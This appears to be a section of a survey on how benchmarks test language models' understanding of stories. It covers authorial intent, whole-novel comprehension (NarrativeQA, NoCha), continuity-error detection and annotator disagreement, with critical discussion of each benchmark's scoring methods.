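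The comparison between kinds of story includes only ten with unreliable narrators, and four writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories. The models date from late 2023, and current ones may do much better. Testing them would probably require the writers again, because language models were poor substitutes as judges of the summaries. Claude gave 85% of the summaries the top rating for analysis, while the writers gave it to 39%. GPT-4's ratings agreed with the writers' a little better, but the correlation was only 0.21.

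### Purpose, and whose purpose it is

Tests of purpose are even rarer. Hamilton and colleagues list only one ready-to-run benchmark for a storyteller's intent, Persuasive Pairs. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the subject. It tests close reading, the detailed analysis of how a text's language produces its meaning, and one of its eleven question types is about why a passage contains a particular stylistic feature, such as a metaphor. This is the same sort of question as why the hotel story reveals whose house it is only after the car has stopped.

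Sui and colleagues drew the 1,331 questions from 49 student essays that had earned at least 80% in an introductory university course on classical literature. GPT-4o extracted the students' points from the essays, and a version of OpenAI's o1 wrote three less convincing alternatives for most questions. The right answer to a question about purpose is therefore a student's interpretation that the instructor found persuasive, and the literary work's author had no part in it. Sui and colleagues accept this, because they think no reading of a literary work is simply correct, but some are clearly more reasonable than others.

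Two of the three works in the exams are translations, so a reader who explains the purpose of an English phrase may be explaining the translator's choice. Neither the student nor the instructor could tell whose choice it was without the original.

On the questions about purpose, the best models scored 67.5%, compared with 22% for guessing. The three human evaluators, all PhD students in the humanities, averaged 60.7%. Sui and colleagues report that people did better than models on ten of the eleven question types, but they compare the best person on each type with the best model. The average of all three people was higher than the best model's score on only three types and tied it on one. The human figures are also very unstable because each person answered only a small part of the test, and on one type, two of the three got every question wrong.

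Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, instead recorded the purpose of each text before it was written. They call the task question archaeology. Fifty-five volunteers chose questions and wrote a short text to answer each one. They worked by hand in a classroom so that nobody could use a language model. For each text, they then wrote two decoys, questions that someone might wrongly think had prompted it. This produced 335 texts.

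One volunteer started from the question "Why do people get upset?" and wrote about how hopes and frustrations build up until a harsh word or a broken promise sets someone off. The decoy questions were why it is hard to stay calm when things go wrong and how small misunderstandings turn into big conflicts. For each text, a system first writes its guess at the question the author was answering, then tries to pick the true question out of the three.

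| | Similarity of the proposed question to the true one | Score when choosing from three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | not tested | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 0.57 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | not tested | 0.35 |
| The writers' own decoys | 0.61 and 0.57 | does not apply |

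Creanga and Dinu conclude that current models surpass people on this task, and that this suggests an advanced understanding of what authors intend. The models did outperform the people in the study, but whether that shows such understanding depends on what the scores measure.

Creanga and Dinu label the first task's results as F1 scores in their table but describe them as average semantic similarity in their discussion. The second description fits the task, because each system wrote a question in its own words. A separate program turns two questions into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Identical questions score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.75 is therefore an average similarity and does not mean that it found the question three times out of four.

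The decoys, which writers designed to be wrong, still scored 0.61 and 0.57 for similarity to the true question. People's guesses scored 0.66, on average only slightly closer to the true question than a deliberate mistake, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were clearly closer. Its guesses scored above 0.8 for 46% of the texts, compared with about 22% for people. This is a real advantage, but a guess can also score high by sharing the true question's topic and phrasing without capturing the writer's aim.

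The multiple-choice task is easier to interpret, since every answer is right or wrong and guessing gives 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and people 0.60. The people agreed with one another on 58% of their choices, where chance would give 34%. Corrected for chance, their agreement is

κ = (0.58 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.36

This is low for a task with a single recorded answer. Creanga and Dinu attribute it to the subjectivity of judging why someone wrote a text. It may also be partly due to the raters, who were student volunteers, and to decoys that fit the text almost as well as the true question. But Gemini scored 0.76, so the text must contain more evidence than the volunteers used.

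Gemini may have found that evidence without considering the writer. On the same measure of similarity, the true question was closer to the text (0.66) than either decoy was (0.57 and 0.54), so a system could do well by choosing the question that the text answers best. Creanga and Dinu found no correlation between the similarity scores and the models' choices, and the word-frequency classifier scored barely above chance. So the models weren't simply counting shared words, but they may still have matched questions to the text in ways that a simple measure misses.

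Judging fit is a legitimate method, and Wimsatt and Beardsley's argument applies almost exactly. If the volunteer succeeded in answering the question, the text shows which question it was, and a good reader needs no insight into the volunteer's mind beyond that. Judging fit and recognizing the writer's intent give different answers only when a writer sets out to answer one question and drifts into another. Creanga and Dinu did not separate out such texts, but some of the items Gemini got wrong could be of this kind.

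A partial-input baseline that uses only the questions would also help, but Creanga and Dinu do not report one. The volunteers thought of the true question before they had a text, and made up the decoys afterwards while looking at the text. In the published example, the true question is the shortest and most general of the three. If that is common, a system could often find the true question from the questions alone, as systems found the right ending in the Story Cloze Test from the endings alone.

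The texts are also short, about 80 words on average, so a whole text is hardly longer than the few sentences needed to answer a local question. They are sincere answers to classroom questions, so what a text is about differs little from why its author wrote it. In a satire such as *A Modest Proposal*, the two differ greatly. The question behind it might be "How could Ireland relieve its poverty?" A reader who took Swift's plan seriously would identify that question as easily as one who recognized the satire, and would get full marks.

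Intent is hard to recover from text alone when the same words could serve different aims. Blasilli and Angelini (2026) describe this problem for misleading charts in *True (VIS) Lies*. A chart whose axis does not start at zero exaggerates a trend, but its maker may have wanted to deceive people or may not have known better. The paper lists nine reasons for a misleading chart, five deliberate and four not. Blasilli and Angelini asked 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to attribute these reasons to charts from tweets about COVID-19, which the models could do to varying extents. The human reference came from 11 visualisation experts, not the people who posted the charts, so the comparison shows whether models agree with informed observers, who may be wrong about the motive.

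Hypothetical intentionalism suggests a way to build such a test for prose. Informed readers recognise a satire partly from what they know about its author and its time, and a passage alone doesn't give a system that information. A designer could present the same paragraph once as a column by a well-known satirist and once as a letter to a city council, and ask each time what the writer wants readers to think of the plan it describes. This would work like a contrast set, except that the information about the writer would change instead of the paragraph.

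## Do benchmarks test whether a story is understood as a coherent whole?

A reader can follow each scene of a novel, including what the characters want and what the writer thinks of them, and still lose track of how the scenes fit together. Questions about single scenes rarely reveal this. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to collect questions about whole stories by not showing the stories to the people who wrote the questions.

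### Questions written from a summary

*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduces a dataset of 46,765 questions about roughly 1,570 books and film scripts. The stories average about 60,000 tokens, and their Wikipedia plot summaries about 650. Online workers read a summary and wrote ten questions with answers, as if testing students who had read the story but not the summary. The website stopped them from copying the summary's wording. In the full version of the task, a system has to answer the questions from the book or script.

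This design makes word matching hard, because the questions take their words from a later description of the story. It should also favour global questions. As *ReadTwice* (2021) points out, one sentence of a summary may cover a whole chapter, so a question that combines two such sentences will probably draw on distant parts of the book. For example, one question about the film *Jacob's Ladder* is which injury leads to Jacob's death. To answer it, a reader has to connect a scene early in the script, where an attacker drives a bayonet into Jacob's stomach, with one at the end, where a doctor in a field hospital pronounces him dead.

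Other questions need much less. One is about the year Rogers, the hero of *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*, wakes from his long sleep. He gives the year in a single paragraph about his age, and it is also in the title. Kočiský and colleagues looked through the questions on three films and found few that merely rephrased a sentence of the script. Most needed a passage of at least several paragraphs, and some needed passages from different parts of the story. Three films are a tiny sample, but they suggest that the typical question falls between local and global.

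The questions also tend to be factual. In a sample of 300, about 31% had a person as the answer and 9% had a reason. Workers were told to avoid questions about the author, so the benchmark leaves out author intent by design.

Kočiský and colleagues scored answers with several measures of word overlap, including ROUGE-L, shown here out of 100.

| | Answering from the summary | Answering from the whole story |
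|---|---|---|
| Best system | 36.3 | 14.0 |
| System that saw only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| People who had read the summary | 57.0 | not tested |

Giving a system extracts from the story raised its score by less than one point over the question alone. This was a failure of 2017 systems, which could not read a whole book and relied on a search program to choose the extracts. The gap between scores on summaries and scores on full stories also means that a "NarrativeQA score" can refer to two very different tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, uses only the summaries, so a system that does well there has understood a page or two of clear prose.

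### Problems with the texts and the scores

People scored only 57 although they had the summary in front of them, which says more about ROUGE-L than about people. The measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers. If that sequence has L words and the two answers have m and n words, the score in its usual form is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

One NarrativeQA question is how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*, and the reference answer is "her son". When answers are scored by word overlap, the correct answer "He is Dana's baby" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. The wrong answer "Her brother" shares one word and scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. NarrativeQA answers average fewer than five words, so a single matching word can change the score a lot.

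Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, examined both the data and the scoring. They found that eight of the 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set came with a text that did not match the summary. Those books had 320 questions, about 6% of the questions on books, that nobody could answer from the text supplied. Another 11 books were not narratives. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests on long texts, had already corrected questions whose main character never appears in the text.

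After removing these books and the plays, Bonomo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku find and rewrite faulty question-answer pairs. It changed 38% of the remaining pairs. That probably overstates how many were faulty, because many of the changes only rephrased pairs the researchers considered acceptable. The model checked each pair against a summary of the book, not the book itself, so it would have missed any mistakes in the summary. The finished dataset has 3,785 questions on 138 books.

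To test the scoring, they had seven language models answer 500 questions from each dataset, and two of the researchers graded every answer from 1 to 5. They then compared the human ranking of the models with the ranking that each automatic measure produced, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Seven models make 21 pairs. On LiteraryQA, ROUGE-L had a τ of 0.06, which is roughly 11 pairs in the same order and 10 reversed, about what chance would produce. METEOR, a word-based measure that also accepts synonyms, reached 0.44. Three LLM judges reached between 0.33 and 0.45 with only the reference answers, and between 0.52 and 0.69 with the summary as well.

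Individual models' scores show how misleading word overlap can be. The judge in this table is Prometheus 2, a small open model trained to grade answers.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Judge's grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| NExtLong 8B | 0.416 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.390 | 2.98 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.337 | 3.15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.330 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.312 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 3.30 |
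| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.230 | 2.86 |

NExtLong has the highest ROUGE-L but the lowest grade, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest grade but almost the lowest ROUGE-L. Overlap measures penalise an answer that is much longer or shorter than the reference, regardless of its content.

With only seven models, the estimates of τ are very uncertain. The plausible range is −0.24 to 0.39 for ROUGE-L and 0.33 to 0.98 for the highest-scoring judge. This is enough evidence to distrust ROUGE-L, but not to identify the best judge. Bonomo and colleagues also say that every judge agreed better with people on the cleaned data, but in their table GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 0.35 to 0.33 in the setting where it saw only the reference answers. The seven models were small or cheap, so their top grade of 3.3 doesn't show how well current models can handle a novel.

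Researchers have been slow to change their methods. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) still scores NarrativeQA by ROUGE-L, and uses only stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, much shorter than the benchmark's average. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) includes STAGE, a newer set of questions on full film scripts, and has a language model judge each answer five times and take the majority verdict. Repeated judging reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

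### Two claims about one novel

The NoCha benchmark avoids the scoring problem by having models label claims about novels as true or false. The novels are recent, which limits how much of them a model can have memorized. The claims come in pairs of nearly identical statements, and a model gets one claim at a time along with the whole book, which averages about 98,600 words. It earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25% on average.

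One example on the NoCha website comes from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens. The false claim is that her skills allow her to do so. She fails because the object is actually a cure for a poison, not a key. A reader who knows this can settle both claims.

For 121 of the pairs, readers judged how much of the book each pair required. The last column gives the average accuracy of the six leading commercial models of mid-2024.

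| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

This is the best evidence for any benchmark so far that a large share of its items are global. QuALITY's readers, by comparison, mostly thought its hard questions needed less than a third of the text. Models also did worse when a pair required more of the book, although the sentence-level figure comes from only about 15 pairs.

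GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. No open-weight model reached 25%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 40.2% here, although it had scored 100% on a popular test of finding one unrelated sentence hidden in a long document. People who had read the novels agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 individual claims (97.4%). If their errors were independent, they would get both claims right in about 95% of pairs.

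GPT-4o was right about 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false ones. If its errors on the two claims in a pair had been unrelated, it would have got both right 58.8% of the time (0.775 × 0.759). A reader who knows the facts behind some pairs and guesses the rest should do better than that, since one fact settles both claims. GPT-4o did slightly worse, as did the other five leading models. They must have tended to give both claims in a pair the same verdict, which would be unexpected from a reader with a consistent understanding of the book.

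One of the published errors is of this sort. The narrator of a murder mystery, *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect*, hints early at how the first victim will die. A model identified these hints when it checked the true claim but reported that there were none when it checked the false one. Other errors came from reading the text too literally. In *Inheritance*, a ghost called Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that described Clover as benevolent, giving as its reason that the book did not explicitly say so. In Kintsch's terms, it had the textbase but did not make an inference that belongs to the situation model.

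Correct labels did not always show understanding either. Three of the researchers checked the explanations that models gave for correct labels on books the researchers had read. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* also tested GPT-4o on extracts instead of whole books. A search program selected the 50 extracts that best matched each claim's wording, about 17% of the book on average, and GPT-4o got 49.7% of pairs right. On the pairs that all the leading models had attempted, it scored 51.0% with the extracts and 58.2% with the full text, so much of what it achieved did not require reading the whole book in order. With the extracts, it got 73.3% of sentence-level pairs right, but only 41.4% of those that required the whole book.

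The models also did better on novels set in the real world. They averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction, where the rules of the world come from the book. The speculative novels were longer, which may explain part of the difference. Length can't explain all of it, because the historical novels were longer than the contemporary ones and the models still scored higher on them.

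These scores come from models several generations old. According to a copy of the NoCha site, the researchers added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. Others still use the test, as in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025). *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) gives more recent results on a different task, in which a model has to supply a quotation missing from a piece of literary analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% of 292 items right, against 50% for human experts and 29.1% for the best open-weight model. Choosing the right quotation takes some grasp of the work as a whole, but a model that has memorised a much-quoted book has an advantage that the experts lack.

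### Backstories and turning points

NoCha's claims are about things that happen in the book, so a search can sometimes find the relevant scene. PRELUDE (2025) instead has the model judge whether an invented backstory for a character fits the novel. The backstory is not in the book, so a search cannot find a matching sentence.

For the story about Mr. Green and the hotel, for example, one invented backstory might be that the old man had lived along that road for thirty years, and another that he had never travelled it before that day. The second can't be right, because he guides the car to his own house and knows that the hotel is nine miles back. No sentence states how well he knows the road, so the reader has to infer it from several events. However, some backstories may be implausible for anybody, and a model could reject those without reading the novel. A partial-input baseline, which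 gives the model the backstory without the book, would measure this.

Other tests target plot structure. Sang and colleagues' survey includes the task of finding a film's turning points, the events after which the story changes direction. In principle this is a good test of understanding the whole story, because whether a scene is a turning point depends on what comes later. However, screenwriters tend to put turning points at predictable places, so a system could use a scene's position in the script as a shortcut.

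### Breaking a story on purpose

Another way to find out whether a reader has a connected picture of a story is to damage the story and see whether the reader notices. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a benchmark on continuity errors, statements that contradict what the rest of the story establishes. Let F be the set of statements that are true in the story, and e one of them. Then e is a continuity error if

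F without e ⇒ not e

A reader who accepts everything else in the story must conclude that e is false. Readers also use their own knowledge to judge this. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to discover the meaning of his last word. This is a contradiction only if the reader assumes that nobody hears the words of a man who dies alone.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend the definition to include the reader's beliefs, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. A belief counts as true in a story if the story's world is closer to the world the reader knows when the belief is true than when it is false. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories may assume that Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, although this is never stated, because nothing suggests that Holmes's London is laid out differently from the real one.

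They made the errors with a procedure that relies on language models for most steps:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts: the introduction, the main conflict and the resolution.
2. It lists the facts that act one establishes and rates how much each matters later. The researchers keep those of middling importance, since changing a trivial fact has no effect and changing a central one makes nonsense of the story.
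3. GPT-4-Turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. A program joins the original act one to the rewritten acts two and three.
5. The program discards stories with no changes or more than five. GPT-4o then looks at the changed lines, and the story survives only if the model finds a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.
6. At least three people check each remaining story, and a majority has to agree that the error is real.

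One of the resulting stories is about Old Man Eckert, a farmer who lives alone and never speaks of his own affairs, and who one day vanishes. In the altered version, the neighbours draw on personal stories Eckert had shared over the years to form theories about his disappearance.

The researchers took old short stories of under 1,200 words from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and altered them to introduce errors. Human checkers reviewed about 300 altered stories and accepted 70% of them. The benchmark combines 207 altered stories with 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A system has to say whether a story contains an error. A stricter score also requires it to pick out at least one sentence with the error and one sentence that the error contradicts.

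Nine undergraduates majoring in English provided the human baseline on 50 of the stories, with three answers per story. Ahuja and colleagues also built a set of 200 longer stories, fairy tales from FairytaleQA averaging 2,703 words.

| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: stricter score | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
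| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before answering | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Program comparing sentences in pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The program in the second-last row checks every pair of sentences for contradictions, ignoring context. It reported a contradiction in almost every story, because a man may be asleep in one sentence and awake in the next without any error. Its failure is good evidence that the task needs more than comparing sentences. To recognise an error, the reader has to know which facts should still hold.

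GPT-4-Turbo wrote parts of every altered story and of no original, so a system could take a shortcut by looking for machine-written prose. It could also recognise that a well-known tale differs from the version it has memorised. Ahuja and colleagues tried replacing the originals with stories that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten consistently from start to finish. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as before, which suggests that they were not relying on the difference in style. The comparison is rough, though, because nobody had checked the rewritten stories for accidental errors.

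### Different mistakes at the same score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's accuracy on the short stories, but it missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms. People found 64% of the errors and were right 84% of the time when they reported one. Claude found 83% and was right 73% of the time. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about three in ten intact stories, compared with about one in eight for people. People's mistakes mostly came from overlooking a detail, probably because they could not keep the whole story in mind.

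The models' errors were more often misinterpretations. The models mistook a character's bluff or pretended kindness for a contradiction. They also miscounted the living characters, misjudged how much time had passed, and flagged magic in fairy tales as a problem.

In one example, a Norwegian tale, a traveller with a white bear spends Christmas Eve in the house of a man called Halvor, and the bear chases away the trolls who feast there every year. The next Christmas, a troll asks whether Halvor still has his big cat. Halvor replies that she is at home under the stove with seven kittens that are even fiercer. The planted error is that the trolls could not find their usual feast, although the family had laid it out for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed this and instead reported as an error that Halvor spoke of the traveller's bear as his own.

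Halvor is lying to frighten the troll away. A reader who knows what he wants will see nothing inconsistent in his reply, so the model failed here to understand a character's goal. Its answer would still count as correct on the yes/no score, since the story does contain an error, but it would be wrong on the stricter score.

Some apparent false alarms were justified. Ahuja and colleagues had people check errors that models had reported in the original stories, and a majority accepted 8 of 37 reports from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini. The researchers left those stories out of the final scores. Some of the original stories evidently have plot holes, so an unaltered story may not be coherent.

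The longer stories were much harder for the models. The best model, o1, reached an accuracy of 0.61, and its score of 0.53 on a stricter measure was barely higher than the score for always answering "no error". But nobody measured how well people do on these stories, and people also tire and forget, so the result can't show that models fall further behind people as stories get longer.

More reasoning did not help much. Raising o3-mini's effort setting from low to high cut the stricter score on long stories from 0.46 to 0.07, mostly because the model began reporting errors nearly everywhere. Ahuja and colleagues observe that reasoning models often stick with a wrong guess once they have made it, and that the number of possible contradictions grows at least with the square of the number of sentences. A 150-sentence story has 11,175 pairs of sentences. A reader with a situation model does not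 have to check every pair, only whether each new sentence fits the current picture of the story.

The same weakness may affect what models write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model call to double-check its reports, flagged errors in 31% of 200 original fairy tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them. It flagged errors in an even larger share of the other models' summaries. In one tale, a dragon sleeps for a year until his brothers wake him to chase a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon was still asleep when he gave chase. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the detector raises many false alarms and the summaries were shorter than the originals. Still, the example suggests that one way to check comprehension is to see whether a summary, even if it omits a great deal, keeps the events that make later ones possible.

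### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

Psychologists planted contradictions in stories long before anyone tested language models this way. In a 1993 study by Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien, readers noticed at once when a sentence conflicted with something much earlier in the story, even if it followed smoothly from the sentence before. The result is some of the best evidence that people keep the whole story in mind as they read.

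de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used materials from this line of research to test language models. They took 18 pairs of short stories from a reading study and wrote seven more with the help of Claude and advice from psychologists. The two stories in a pair are the same except for a passage near the beginning. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions, but only one of them has established that she is a vegetarian. Since the critical sentence is identical, any difference in how a model treats it must come from what the story said earlier.

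They looked first at what happens inside six open-weight models. One measure was perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For a sentence of n tokens, each with probability p given everything before it, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p)

A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. For every model, the critical sentence had a higher perplexity when it contradicted the story.

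The other measure was a probe, a simple classifier that labels stories as coherent or incoherent using only the model's internal activations. Depending on the model, the probes were right between 80% and 96% of the time at the end of the critical sentence, but between 60% and 82% of the time by the end of the story.

The models' explicit answers were much less sensitive. Each model rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the instructions. These are the mean ratings:

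| Model | Coherent version | Incoherent version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 |

Only the first two models lowered their ratings by a point or more, and asking for a true-or-false answer instead did not help. Llama 3.1 70B, which separated the stories best, was also one of the two models whose activations still carried the most information at the end of the story. This is consistent with smaller models encoding the contradiction and then losing it.

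The contrast between activations and ratings is less stark than it looks, because the researchers told the probe where the critical sentence was and trained it on examples of both kinds of story. The rating had to be based on the whole story, without that help. The researchers also report no human ratings on the same scale, and a person who noticed Mary's cheeseburger might still give an otherwise sensible story a 5 or a 6.

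De Langis and colleagues also compared two sorts of contradiction. In 15 of the pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event clashes with the setting, as when Tim puts on faded jeans for a formal restaurant. They conclude that models are more sensitive to contradictions of setting than of trait, probably because general knowledge about restaurants helps with Tim's jeans, while a reader can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

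The explanation is plausible, but the perplexity figures support it only weakly. For Llama 3.1 70B on the original 18 pairs, a contradiction raised mean perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7 in the trait stories and from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories. The increase for settings is larger in absolute terms, but those sentences were already harder to predict, and the ratios are almost the same, 1.9 for traits and 2.0 for settings. For Qwen2.5 72B the order reverses, with ratios of 2.2 for traits and 1.9 for settings. The probes were also generally more accurate on the setting stories, which is better evidence, though it comes from few stories.

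The comparison with people is weaker still. Readers took about 1.97 seconds over the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1.91 seconds in the trait stories, which is not a significant difference. But these times combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show whether the contradiction slowed readers equally in both kinds of story. The researchers had too little data to test this.

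Perplexity and the probes may detect only surprise, not incoherence. Good stories are full of surprises that make sense, and de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs can't separate the two. In some of the older reading experiments, adding a detail that explained the apparent contradiction reduced readers' difficulty but did not quite eliminate it. A third version of Mary's story could likewise mention that she gives up her diet one day a year, and that this is the day. The cheeseburger should still be a little unexpected to a model that followed the story, but the model should rate the story as coherent.

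## How do readers and models differ when a question has several good answers?

People who had read the novels in NoCha agreed with its answer key on 97.4% of claims about what happens in them. Creanga and Dinu's volunteers, who had to pick the question behind each short text, agreed with one another far less, at 0.36 after correction for chance. The workers who sorted characters' motives into Maslow's categories reached only about 0.3. Readers mostly agree about events and differ more about motives, themes and intent. Hamilton and colleagues allowed for this by classing 19 of their fifty narrative tasks as perspectival. Some differences between readers are errors, but a benchmark with one right answer per question counts them all as errors.

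### Why readers disagree

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace disagreement among annotators to the data, the task and the annotators themselves. Some answers are careless, as when people misread the question, click the wrong option, or hurry to earn more. In one study they survey, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

Other disagreements come from vague questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which concerns judgements of essays, describes criteria with an unclear cut-off, where readers look at the same thing but differ on how much is enough. "Was the old man unkind to Mr. Green?" is vague in this way, since two readers could agree on everything he did and still answer differently. They would probably agree on a more specific question, such as whether he knowingly made Mr. Green drive further than necessary.

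Readers also bring different background knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Jonathan Swift is more likely to take *A Modest Proposal* at face value. Culture may matter too. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, give the example of Aesop's ant, who refuses to share his food with the grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should share. Wu and Piper had 588 people from 14 language groups each write a moral for a summary of a novel. Two morals for the same story scored about 0.42 for similarity in meaning when the writers came from different language groups, and only about 0.01 higher when they came from the same one, so most of the variation was between individuals.

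Finally, the text may allow two readings. In an exchange from *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), one speaker promises a lot of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". Whole stories can be ambiguous too. The annotators in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) often disagreed about whether a story began in calm or in the middle of trouble, and the researchers thought many of the conflicting readings were valid.

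Researchers can separate errors from valid differences by asking people for their reasons and showing them those reasons again later. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of statements according to whether one statement follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and write a sentence justifying each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

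In one pair, the first statement is that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator originally thought the second statement followed from the first, and another thought it contradicted the first. Both later rejected their own reasons. The other two had said that you can't tell anything about the highest price from a low one, and everyone accepted this.

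The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed labels that annotators had withdrawn. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. Even then, the pairs had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels each. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these figures don't show how common errors or valid differences are in general. The method is slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, but it isn't specific to short statements. Readers who disagree about a character's motive could explain and review their answers in the same way.

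### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers judge whether the narrators in two sets of 100 stories are reliable, and they agree on 80 stories in each set. Each reader calls 50 narrators unreliable in the first set below and 15 in the second.

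| | Both say unreliable | Both say reliable | They disagree | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Set 2 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 | 0.22 |

The readers agree equally often in both sets, but in the second they would agree about three-quarters of the time just by calling nearly every narrator reliable. They agree on only five unreliable narrators there, and that is the agreement that matters in that set. Krippendorff's alpha extends this correction for chance agreement to more than two raters, and can count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one.

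Xu and Jurgens point out that neither statistic separates ambiguity from unreliable annotators. A kappa of 0.22 could mean that the readers were careless or that the narrators were hard to judge, and these problems need opposite remedies.

High agreement can also mislead, because a reliable panel may still be measuring the wrong thing, which is a problem of construct validity. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, studied 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five online workers. Each group's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the two sets of averages were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the workers' ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on the system.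 The experts had seen one another's scores before their final round, which probably raised their agreement but doesn't explain why the workers agreed on something else.

### What each way of scoring rewards

Suppose ten readers give a moral for "The Ant and the Grasshopper". Six say that hard work pays off, three say that people with plenty should share, and one says that nobody should count on charity. The main methods of scoring a system's answer use these responses quite differently.

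| Method | What earns credit | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Hard work pays off" | The other four readers' answers |
| Several reference answers | Any of the three morals | How common each one is, and good morals nobody listed |
| Distribution of human answers | A 60/30/10 split | The reasons behind the answers |
| Expert rubric | The points one expert requires | Points another expert would require |
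| LLM judge | Whatever the judge model accepts | Reliability on individual answers |

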